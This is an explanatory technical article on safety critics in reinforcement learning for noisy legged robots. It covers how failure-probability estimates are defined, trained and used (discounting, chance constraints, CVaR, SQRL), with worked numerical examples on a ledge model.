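# Safety critics in reinforcement learning for noisy robots: using failure probabilities to shape policy updates

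## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what a safety critic adds

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. A physical robot can be damaged by its errors, and a legged one that falls often enough while learning to walk will break. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely the robot is to fail if it takes a given action and then follows its current behaviour. The training program improves this function alongside the behaviour, and uses the estimates to steer learning or to stop a risky action before the robot carries it out. Robots move and sense imprecisely, so even a good action sometimes ends badly, which makes it harder to determine whether such critics keep failures rare.

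### One robot and its task

Minitaur is a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), a simulated Minitaur that can already walk at 0.3 metres per second must learn to reach 0.4 without falling. To go faster, it has to try new gaits, and some of them tip it over.

The physical walking robot in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the basic terms. The *state* describes the robot at one instant with 112 numbers: eight motor angles, the roll and pitch of the body and how fast each is changing, plus a short history of earlier readings and commands. The *action* is the command for the next fiftieth of a second, which sets how far each leg swings and extends. A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.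 After every step the program computes a *reward*, a number that goes up with distance walked and down with jerky joints, a rolling body or front legs folded underneath. An *episode* is one run of at most 500 steps, or ten seconds, and it ends early if the robot falls. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the aim is to find a policy with a high expected return.

The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The program has no access to this function, only to samples from it. Each sample (state, action, reward, next state) is stored in a *replay buffer*, from which the program draws random batches for training. The physical Minitaur learned to walk this way at 0.32 metres per second in about 400 episodes, or two hours. A person had to reset it after falls, and Haarnoja and colleagues named the lack of a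 safety layer as a main obstacle to training bigger robots the same way.

### Why safety becomes a probability

A *failure* is entry into a state that the designer has declared unsafe, such as a fall or a collision, and it ends the episode. The robot and its surroundings are not fully predictable, so an action cannot always be classed as either safe or unsafe under a given policy. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) attributes this unpredictability to imperfect models of the robot's dynamics, noisy sensors, and surroundings that nobody has fully characterised. The survey writes the next state as a function of the current state, the command and a random disturbance, which is the transition probability in another notation.

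Contact with the ground adds uncertainty when a robot walks. A foot that slips or lands slightly early changes the forces on the whole body, and the sensors detect this late or not at all. The policy also adds randomness during training by sampling actions from a probability distribution, because a robot that only repeats its best known action never finds a better one.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls the strict division into safe and unsafe states unrealistic under these conditions, and measures safety by the probability of no failure over a given time horizon. That probability depends heavily on the length of the horizon. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, it has about a 5% chance of falling during a 500-step episode. Over the 160,000 steps of Minitaur's two-hour training, it would fall about 16 times, even though no single action would look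 dangerous.

### Soft actor-critic

Much of the work on safety critics builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. It trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic*, written $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

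In each round the program draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and computes a target for the critic:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy $\pi$ in the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic's prediction for the next state serves as an estimate of all later rewards. The program moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards $y$, then adjusts the actor to make actions with a high $Q$ more likely, and repeats.

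The logarithm in the target is an entropy bonus, weighted by the temperature $\alpha$. It keeps the robot exploring by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. In simulation, Minitaur can get stuck "diving forward", which often ends in a fall, and Haarnoja and colleagues found that keeping the entropy up let the policy escape this behaviour. Soft actor-critic also trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower of their predictions, because the actor otherwise drifts towards actions the critic overrates.

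The target depends on how an episode ends. After a fall there is no future to predict, so the bracketed term drops out. If the episode only reaches its time limit, the robot could have kept walking, so the term stays. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list confusing these two endings as one reason soft actor-critic had lagged behind proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method for training legged robots in simulation. PPO discards its data after each update, which is tolerable in a simulator but a serious drawback on hardware. After they fixed the handling of timeouts and made a few other corrections, soft actor-critic matched PPO on seven simulated legged robots over rough terrain. Telling a fall from a timeout matters even more for a critic that learns only from failures.

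### Adding a limit

A designer can discourage falls by giving the robot a large negative reward for falling. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011; first published in a journal in 2005) object that the designer then doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. The penalty determines how much each fall reduces the robot's total reward, but a designer usually wants to limit how often falls happen.

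A *constrained Markov decision process* makes room for that limit. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c$ and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable weight on the safety constraint that rises while the policy violates the limit and falls when there is slack. The designer picks the limit and training finds the weight.

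Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, applied this to Minitaur. Their constraint keeps the body's pitch within 15 degrees and its roll within 30. In simulation, with five random seeds, the constrained robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 times for soft actor-critic with no safety term. When they used a fixed penalty instead of the multiplier, the best-tuned weight led to even fewer falls, but a weight a hundred times larger reduced the robot's reward. The multiplier's advantage is that nobody has to search for the right weight, a process that would itself cause falls on a real robot.

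### Where the second critic enters

Ha and colleagues trained a second critic beside the one that predicts return. It predicts future tilt margins, so its output is a safety score and cannot be read as a probability. If the program instead trains the second critic on whether the robot failed, the output becomes an estimate of failure risk. The training loop changes little:

1. The policy draws an action, and the robot executes it.
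2. The program stores the transition in the replay buffer, with a flag that records whether the robot failed.
3. The return critic learns from the stored rewards.
4. The safety critic learns from the stored failure flags, by the same kind of update.
5. The actor shifts towards actions with high predicted return, taking account of predicted risk.

Designers use the risk estimate in three ways. They can *inform* the policy update by subtracting a fixed multiple of the predicted risk from the actor's objective, which discourages riskier actions but doesn't cap the total risk. They can *constrain* the update by setting a risk threshold and using a Lagrange multiplier or another method to push the policy back under it. Or they can *filter* actions after the policy samples them, rejecting or replacing any whose predicted risk is too high before the robot executes them.

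Oh's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field along the same line, between methods that update the policy under constraints and methods that change actions during exploration. A penalty or a limit works through many small changes to the policy, so it can't stop a robot that is about to take a bad action. A filter can change that action immediately, and it can also protect a policy that learned without any safety signal. Jang and colleagues used a filter this way on a robot arm preparing food, with a policy that had learned by imitation. However, the policy underneath may keep proposing dangerous actions and come to depend on the filter to correct them.

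Some methods use a safety critic both to filter actions and to shape training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) filter a simulated quadruped's actions by making the smallest change that improves predicted safety. They also add a training term that reduces the mismatch between the policy's proposed actions and the filtered ones. They report fewer catastrophic failures at competitive returns under action noise, pushes and changes of terrain.

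### Where the idea came from

Geibel and Wysotzki defined the risk of a state as the probability that the policy, starting there, ends in an error state. They showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate this risk. The learner receives a penalty of 1 when the process fails and 0 otherwise. Failure ends the episode, so the total penalty is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of failure. A second value function, trained on this penalty without discounting, therefore predicts risk.

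Their algorithm starts with the policy of least risk and gradually increases the weight on return until the risk in some state exceeds the user's threshold. They tested it on a six-by-six grid where 21% of moves go astray, with a threshold of 0.13. Maximizing return alone raised the risk in two more cells above the threshold, but the algorithm found a policy that kept both below it. They also applied it to a chemical feed tank with random inflows. They could not guarantee that the algorithm would converge when it used neural networks instead of tables, which a robot requires.

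Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) developed a similar estimate in *Leave no Trace* to reduce the labour of resetting a robot after each attempt. They trained one policy to do the task and another to undo it. The reset policy's critic scores each action before the robot takes it, and if the score is too low, the reset policy takes over. When the reset policy's reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the score estimates the probability of a successful reset. On a simulated running robot near a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as standard training and ended with a higher reward. However, the score measures recoverability under one reset policy, and a robot may be unable to return to its starting position even when it is in no danger.

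In 2020 several groups trained critics directly on failure. Srinivasan and colleagues used their critic both to constrain policy updates and to filter actions, without a reset policy. Oh classifies their work with two other methods from that period, Conservative Safety Critics and Recovery RL. Conservative Safety Critics redraws actions until one passes the safety check, while Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high.

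### Failures during training and after it

Brunke and colleagues call for a low failure rate both while the robot learns and after it has learned, since achieving one does not guarantee the other. Failures during training damage hardware and take up time. Each reset of the Minitaur robot took more than 12 seconds, longer than the episode before it. These failures are also hard to avoid entirely, because a safety critic needs examples of failure to learn from. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic first in an easier setting, where failures do little harm.

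A fall rate measured during training does not carry over to the finished robot, because the conditions change. After training, the policy no longer needs to explore. When Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic on simulated benchmarks, they used the policy's average action instead of a random draw. This removes one source of noise, which can lower the fall rate, but new terrain or a heavier load can raise it.

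The 40 falls that Ha and colleagues report all happened during learning, whereas *COP-Q* (2026) counts the falls of the finished policy over 1,000 test episodes. That policy falls no more often than those of rival methods, with the clearest gain on a humanoid. Small test sets provide much weaker evidence. The physical Minitaur recovered from pushes in all ten trials, which is encouraging, but a robot with a 25% chance of falling in each trial would still get through ten without a fall about 6% of the time.

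## Stating the safety requirement as a probability

To train towards or test a requirement such as "the robot should fall in at most 5% of runs", the designer has to specify which states count as failure, how many steps a run lasts, where the robot starts, and whether the 5% is an average over starting positions or a limit for each one. These choices can change the measured probability severalfold even if the robot's behavior stays the same.

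### A robot on a ledge

Suppose a robot walks along a narrow ledge under a fixed policy. At each step, if it is in the centre, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. If it is at the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.1. These probabilities include the effects of motor noise, sensor noise and randomness in the policy.

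The *failure probability* over $n$ steps is the chance of at least one failure within those steps. Call it $F_n(C)$ from the centre and $F_n(E)$ from the edge. Both are 0 when $n = 0$, and after that each follows from the values one step shorter:

$$F_n(C) = 0.9\,F_{n-1}(C) + 0.1\,F_{n-1}(E)$$
$$F_n(E) = 0.1 + 0.5\,F_{n-1}(C) + 0.4\,F_{n-1}(E)$$

Starting from the centre, the robot falls within two steps only if it drifts on the first and falls on the second, which has probability 0.01. The probability of falling is 0.118 within 10 steps and about 0.765 within 100 steps. The *survival probability* over 100 steps, the probability that the robot does not fall, is therefore about 0.235.

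The definition of failure matters as much as the horizon. If a designer declares the edge itself unsafe to keep some margin, the failure probability over 10 steps rises from 0.118 to 0.651, although the robot falls no more often than before.

The starting position matters most over short runs. A robot that starts at the edge falls within 10 steps with probability 0.247. If nine runs in ten start at the centre and the rest at the edge, the average probability is 0.131, which meets a limit of 0.15 even though the probability from the edge exceeds it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) averages over a distribution of starting states, whereas *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires the limit to hold from every state in the safe set.

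Some designers limit the probability of failure at each step instead of over the whole run. *ROSCOM*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, does this for robots with noisy sensors and converts the per-step limit into a safety margin. If the noise is Gaussian with zero mean and a standard deviation of 1 cm, a robot that keeps 2.3 cm inside its boundary has a 99% probability of staying safe at that step.

A 99% chance of staying safe at each step guarantees only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. According to Mestres and colleagues, the failure probability over $H$ steps stays below $\epsilon$ if the risk at each step stays below $1-(1-\epsilon)^{1/H}$. For a 1% limit over 500 steps, the risk per step must stay below about 1 in 50,000 to meet this condition. The rule is cautious because it treats every step as if it were the riskiest one. On the ledge, the riskiest step has a 0.1 chance of a fall,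 so the rule guarantees 35% survival over 10 steps, but the robot survives 88% of 10-step runs that start from the centre.

### What discounting does to the number

A critic that predicted $F_n$ would need to know how many steps remain. Most safety critics avoid this by discounting, as return critics do. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that, with a discount factor, the program can learn and use the same function at every time step.

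The *discounted failure probability* is the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the step at which the first failure happens. A run without failure contributes 0. For a fixed policy, the score obeys a simple recursion:

$$D(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, D(s'), \qquad D(\text{failure}) = 1$$

On the ledge this gives two linear equations:

$$D(C) = \gamma\,[\,0.9\,D(C) + 0.1\,D(E)\,]$$
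$$D(E) = \gamma\,[\,0.5\,D(C) + 0.4\,D(E) + 0.1\,]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation for the centre reduces to $0.19\,D(C) = 0.09\,D(E)$, so the edge scores 2.11 times as high as the centre. Putting that into the other equation gives $D(C) \approx 0.10$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same steps give $D(C) \approx 0.58$.

| Measure of risk | From the centre | From the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall within 10 steps | 0.118 | 0.247 |
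| Fall within 100 steps | 0.765 | 0.799 |
| Discounted score, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.100 | 0.211 |
| Discounted score, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Fall at any time | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows from the same equations with $\gamma = 1$, whose only solution is 1 for both states. It also follows directly from the robot's chance of falling within the next two steps, which is at least 0.01 from either position. Its chance of surviving $2n$ steps is therefore at most $0.99^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Starting from the centre, the robot lasts 70 steps on average.

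A discounted score is also the probability that the robot falls during a run, but the run's length is random rather than fixed. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that discounted and fixed-length formulations agree when the length of the run follows a geometric distribution. This means that the run has probability $1-\gamma$ of ending before each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such runs average 99 steps, but half stop before step 69, which is why the score of 0.58 is well below the 100-step figure of 0.765.

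An operator therefore can't use the critic's score as the probability that the robot will fall during a 100-step job. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that falls in three jobs out of four would meet a limit of 0.15 on the discounted score. Raising the discount factor doesn't solve the problem in general. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the score from the centre is 0.93, which overstates the 100-step risk, and a value of $\gamma$ that matched the risk on this ledge would be wrong on another.

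Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy falls at the first step in 20% of runs and is safe afterwards, while another is safe for 50 steps and then falls at step 51 in half of its runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their discounted failure scores are 0.18 and 0.002, so the policy that falls more often looks nearly eighty times safer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the scores are 0.20 and 0.30, which is the correct order. Discounting does less harm when a critic only compares actions whose dangers are equally far ahead.

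### Chance constraints and cost budgets

A *chance constraint* keeps the failure probability below a stated limit $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta$$

According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most research doesn't solve this problem directly. The event concerns the whole run, so the program can't simply add up a cost at each step. Researchers usually substitute a *cumulative-cost constraint*, the limit $d$ on expected total cost that defines a constrained Markov decision process. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total cost is the number of violations.

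The expected number of violations is never below the probability of at least one violation, because a run with three violations counts three times towards the expected number but only once towards the probability. If someone puts the robot back in the centre of the ledge after every fall and the count continues, the expected number of falls in 100 steps is about 1.41, while the probability of at least one is still 0.765. If the episode ends at the first fall, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the count can't exceed 1 and both figures are 0.765.

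A designer can therefore enforce a chance constraint by limiting expected violations to $\delta$, as Chen and colleagues prove, but this limit may be much too strict. For example, a drone might stray into a forbidden zone on 1% of flights and spend 20 steps there each time. Its failure probability is 0.01, which meets a 1% limit, but its expected number of violations is 0.2. To reduce that number to 0.01 without shortening the visits, the drone would have to stray on only 1 flight in 2,000.

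Chen and colleagues also bound the reward that this strictness costs. If the policy is flexible enough to represent any choice of actions, the best return under the chance constraint exceeds the best return under the cost budget by at most

$$\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum of the budgeted problem, with cost measured as the share of steps that are unsafe. The multiplier is large when safety is hard to achieve, so the possible loss is greatest on difficult tasks. At $\delta = 0$ the two problems are the same, because an expected count of zero and a failure probability of zero both rule out any violation.

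Discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and aerial robots, adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for each unsafe step, subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$ for each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. This implies the chance constraint if the total is undiscounted, but discounting can let the failure probability exceed $\delta$ by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

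The same work offers a correction that restores the guarantee by shrinking the allowance per step to

$$\delta\,\frac{\gamma^T(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T+1}}$$

This in effect assumes that every violation comes at the last step, where discounting gives it the least weight. For $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowance falls to 58% of its undiscounted value, which a designer might accept. For $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls to about 1/3,700, which leaves hardly any room to act.

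Cost budgets can also be too loose. Chen and colleagues object that an ordinary budget permits violations in every run if there are few enough of them. A limit on the average share of unsafe steps has the same weakness, because a robot that is unsafe 1% of the time could have one violation in every 100-step run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* therefore describes this average safety as necessary but not sufficient for keeping a whole run safe.

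Chen and colleagues derived a gradient for the probability itself, so a program can train directly on the chance constraint without a substitute. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) takes another direct approach. Its program checks for violations over a fixed number of steps while optimising the return over an unlimited run. It then tests the candidate policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if the upper confidence bound on each violation probability is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", meaning that the evidence is too thin to accept the policy.

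### When some failures are worse than others

A failure probability counts a stumble onto a mat and a two-metre drop onto concrete equally. A designer can assign them different costs, but a limit on the expected cost may still hide the difference. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

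*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,C \mid C \ge q_\alpha\,]$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of a run, and $q_\alpha$, the *value at risk*, is the cost that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the mean of the worst tenth, which is 100 in the example above. Oh treats a limit on the value at risk as a chance constraint. The average of the worst runs can't be lower than their cut-off, so keeping $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ below $d$ also keeps the chance of a cost above $d$ at or below $\alpha$.

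CVaR adds nothing when the cost only records whether the robot fell. If the robot falls with probability $p$, CVaR equals $p/\alpha$ until it reaches 1, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting $p$. CVaR becomes useful when the cost also reflects how bad the failure was or how long it lasted.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built CVaR into soft actor-critic. They motivate it with a two-step task in which moving earns a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and standing still earns neither. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 keeps its expected cost below the limit of 1.95, but in 81% of runs it moves twice and exceeds the limit. Their safety critic therefore has two networks, one for the mean cost $\mu$ and one for the variance $\sigma^2$. It treats the cost as Gaussian, which gives CVaR a closed form:

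$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The actor pays a penalty proportional to this figure, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

The Gaussian assumption is doubtful for robots, whose costs are often near zero in most runs and very large in a few. The policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives 63 when the true CVaR is 100. In their later article, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian critic may underestimate cost, and add a more cautious version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets its multiplier from the critic's own estimate,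 so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak.

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) keeps the Gaussian formula but drops the multiplier, which tends to oscillate. It bounds how much CVaR can change when the policy changes slightly, and allows only small updates that keep the bound within the limit. A policy trained this way in simulation drove a wheeled Jackal robot among real obstacles ten times without a collision, whereas a policy trained with a limit on expected cost collided in four of ten runs. WCSAC also had no collisions, but its total reward was −0.6, against 12.5 for TRC, because it had become too cautious to do the task. The difference in reward is large, but ten runs is a small sample.

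Newer results are less encouraging. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods that limit expected cost on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one with a mean cost of 19, under the budget of 25, still had a CVaR of 139. Stricter constraints, including some based on CVaR, pushed the return towards zero, and costs in the worst episodes remained far over budget.

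On simulated running and hopping robots, several methods brought the tail within budget, and WCSAC did so on two of the four robots. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail only where safe, high-return episodes are common. Their locomotion cost counts steps above a speed limit, so these results don't show that falls are rare.

### Safety without a time limit

Choosing a horizon or a discount factor is partly arbitrary, and *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) uses neither. It gives the system a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state and 0 otherwise, and it modifies the system so that it can never leave an unsafe state. A run that never fails then has a long-run average reward of 1, while the average for a run that fails tends to 0 because it earns nothing after the failure.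 The expected average therefore equals the probability of staying safe forever.

Omidi and colleagues maximise this average with a linear program, which finds the safest policy and its probability of permanent safety from every starting state. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a moving mass. The boundaries of safe regions computed with an earlier, discounted method shifted with the discount rate and matched theirs only without discounting. The region from which the pendulum stays safe with at least 40% probability was nearly twice as large as the region of certain safety.

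The method needs known dynamics and a grid of states, 201 by 201 for the pendulum, so it doesn't carry over directly to a legged robot with a hundred state variables. It also needs the noise to be bounded. Omidi and colleagues drew disturbances from a normal distribution but clamped them to a fixed range, so from some states a controller can always counteract even the worst disturbance.

Mestres and colleagues point out that without such a bound on the noise, the system leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1, whatever the controller does. If every step carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of a push too strong for any action to correct, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is at most $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. A robot that takes 50 steps a second would then last less than six hours on average. Real pushes have some physical limit, but engineers rarely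 know it, and Mestres and colleagues argue that assuming a known bound makes controllers overly conservative.

Under unbounded noise, the average-reward score is 0 for every policy, so it can't be used to compare them. The ledge has the same problem even though each step has only three possible outcomes. The score is 0 from both the centre and the edge, and it would still be 0 if the robot lasted a million times longer before its inevitable fall. Mestres and colleagues therefore return to a finite horizon. The alternative is to measure how quickly the survival probability shrinks, which on the ledge is about 1.5% per step in the long run.

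## Training a critic to predict failure

A safety critic has to estimate the probability of failure from records that show only whether the robot failed at each step. It can do this because the recursion for the discounted failure probability relates the risk of an action to the risk of the states that follow.

### From the recursion to a loss

The program draws a transition from the replay buffer and a next action $a'$ from a policy, then computes a target:

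$$y = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } s' \text{ is a failure} \\ \gamma\,\bar{Q}_{\text{safe}}(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then adjusts the critic's weights slightly to reduce the squared error $(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - y)^2$. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic this way, except that they attach the failure flag to the failed state itself, which gives the same values.

By minimizing squared error, the critic learns a probability from yes-or-no records. Suppose the robot takes the same action in the same state ten times, falling immediately one time and staying safe the other nine. One target is $\gamma$ and nine are 0, so the prediction that minimizes the total squared error is their average, $0.1\gamma$.

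The bar on $\bar{Q}_{\text{safe}}$ marks a *target network*, a copy of the critic whose weights follow the original with a delay. Without the delay, raising the estimate for one state would often also raise it for the similar state that follows. That would raise the target again, and the estimates could drift upwards together.

As in soft actor-critic, the target excludes the critic's prediction after a failure but includes it after a timeout. Setting the target to 0 after a timeout would record a stumbling robot as perfectly safe.

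### How one failure spreads backwards

Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere and the buffer contains one fall. In the first round of updates, only the last transition before the fall gets a target above zero. In the second round, the preceding transition also gets one, because its next state now has a nonzero estimate. The label moves back one step per round and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time.

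When outcomes are random, the label also mixes with records of steps that went well. On the ledge from the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and exact averages in place of samples, the estimates develop as follows:

| Round of updates | Centre | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| Final value | 0.100 | 0.211 |

After ten rounds, the estimate for the centre is still about a third too low. Real training is slower, because each batch covers only a few transitions and the target network lags. A higher discount factor gives more weight to failures further ahead but also slows learning. In the long run, the remaining error on the ledge halves about every 6 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ and every 28 rounds with $\gamma = 0.99$.

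Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels, with a default of only 0.7. At that setting, an inevitable fall scores 0.70 one step ahead, 0.24 four steps ahead and 0.08 seven steps ahead.

### Whose failures the critic should predict

The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next. A step towards an edge is more dangerous if the robot then starts to run than if it stops, so a safety critic always predicts failures under a particular policy.

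The replay buffer mixes data from every policy the robot has used, including the nearly random ones from the start of training. Suppose half the visits to a state come from an early policy that then fell 40% of the time, and half from the current policy, which falls 2% of the time. A critic trained on the recorded outcomes will estimate the risk at about 21%. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that such a critic can classify even a cautious action as unsafe, because reckless actions followed it in the data.

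Drawing a new $a'$ from the current policy removes much of this bias. The recorded next state depends on the robot's physics, which do not change when the policy does. However, the target then relies on the critic's estimate for an action that may not be in the buffer.

The critic also becomes outdated as the policy changes. If a robot has learned to walk slowly and then tries to run, it reaches states that its old data barely cover. Training only on recent data helps, but recent data from a good policy contain few failures. Ju and colleagues point out that a critic trained on such data can lose its ability to predict the kinds of failure found in earlier data.

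Another option is to train the critic alongside a policy whose only aim is to stay safe. The critic then estimates how well the robot could avoid failure if that were its only goal. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a problem with this approach for a robot that handles a bag. A purely cautious policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets few training examples of dragging it along the table. But the critic must evaluate such actions when it filters a policy that does the task.

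### SQRL: learning about danger in an easier setting

Srinivasan and colleagues called their method SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. It trains the critic and policy first on a task where failures are tolerable, then moves both to a harder task where they are not. The pre-training phase repeats three steps:

1. Soft actor-critic improves the policy on the easier task, using the full replay buffer.
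2. The robot runs a few new episodes with risky actions removed, and the program stores them in a smaller, separate buffer.
3. The safety critic learns from this smaller buffer, so its data stay close to the current policy.

To remove risky actions, the program applies a mask to the policy:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

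where $\epsilon$ is the risk threshold, 0.1 by default. During pre-training, the program favours actions whose predicted risk is just below $\epsilon$. These carry the most information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies. The designer also tunes $\epsilon$ and the safety discount in this phase, because trying out different values on the harder task would cause failures there.

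In the fine-tuning phase, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those above the threshold and picks among the rest, favoring those more likely under the policy. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, this action usually steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode. The actor's objective also gains a term $\nu\,(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}})$, where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, so that the policy itself learns to propose safer actions.

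Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves with noisy actions towards a goal beyond two lava pits, and can either cross a narrow bridge between them or take a longer way round. The point fell into the lava about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. In another task, the Minitaur robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster. It fell about three times as often when trained using soft actor-critic with the same pre-training but no safety critic.

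The third task was to rotate a cube in a five-fingered robot hand. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain soft actor-critic rotated it better because SQRL's critic overestimated the risk of failure. On Minitaur, continuing to train the critic during fine-tuning raised the reward considerably, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to less pessimistic estimates.

These failure rates leave out the falls during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for Minitaur. SQRL therefore moves many of the failures to a setting where they do less harm, and its value depends on having such a setting.

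In another test on the navigation task, the point consistently took the long way around the pits with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between them with a threshold of 0.2, across several trials. The threshold therefore changes how much risk the policy takes, but the test only compared routes, so it doesn't show whether failures occurred at the stated rate. With the discount of 0.65 used for this task, even a fall that is certain to happen four steps ahead scores only 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.2.

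### What the safety theorem assumes

SQRL comes with a theorem: every policy the robot uses during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below $\epsilon$. The proof needs four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
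- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

A neural network trained on a limited number of falls will not be exact. The implementation also departs from the theory by drawing $a'$ from the unmasked policy to compute targets. Early in training the critic rejected almost every action, and targets based on the masked policy would have blocked too many useful ones. The critic therefore predicts the failures of a different policy from the one the robot follows.

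Full coverage is just as hard to achieve. Fine-tuning is meant to teach the robot something new, and a Minitaur that walks faster will reach body positions it never reached at the slower speed. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of these unfamiliar inputs to future work.

The assumption about direct failures excludes much of the risk that noise creates. If every dangerous action has a large chance of immediate failure, an exact critic without discounting can mask them all, so the robot never falls. But motor noise and uneven ground give many actions a small chance of failure. On the ledge, a step from the edge leads to a fall with probability 0.1, so the assumption fails for any threshold of 0.1 or higher.

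The last assumption is too weak for the proof. A robot that has tipped too far to recover can still be in a safe state one step later because it has not yet hit the ground. This case satisfies the assumption, but no available action has a low risk.

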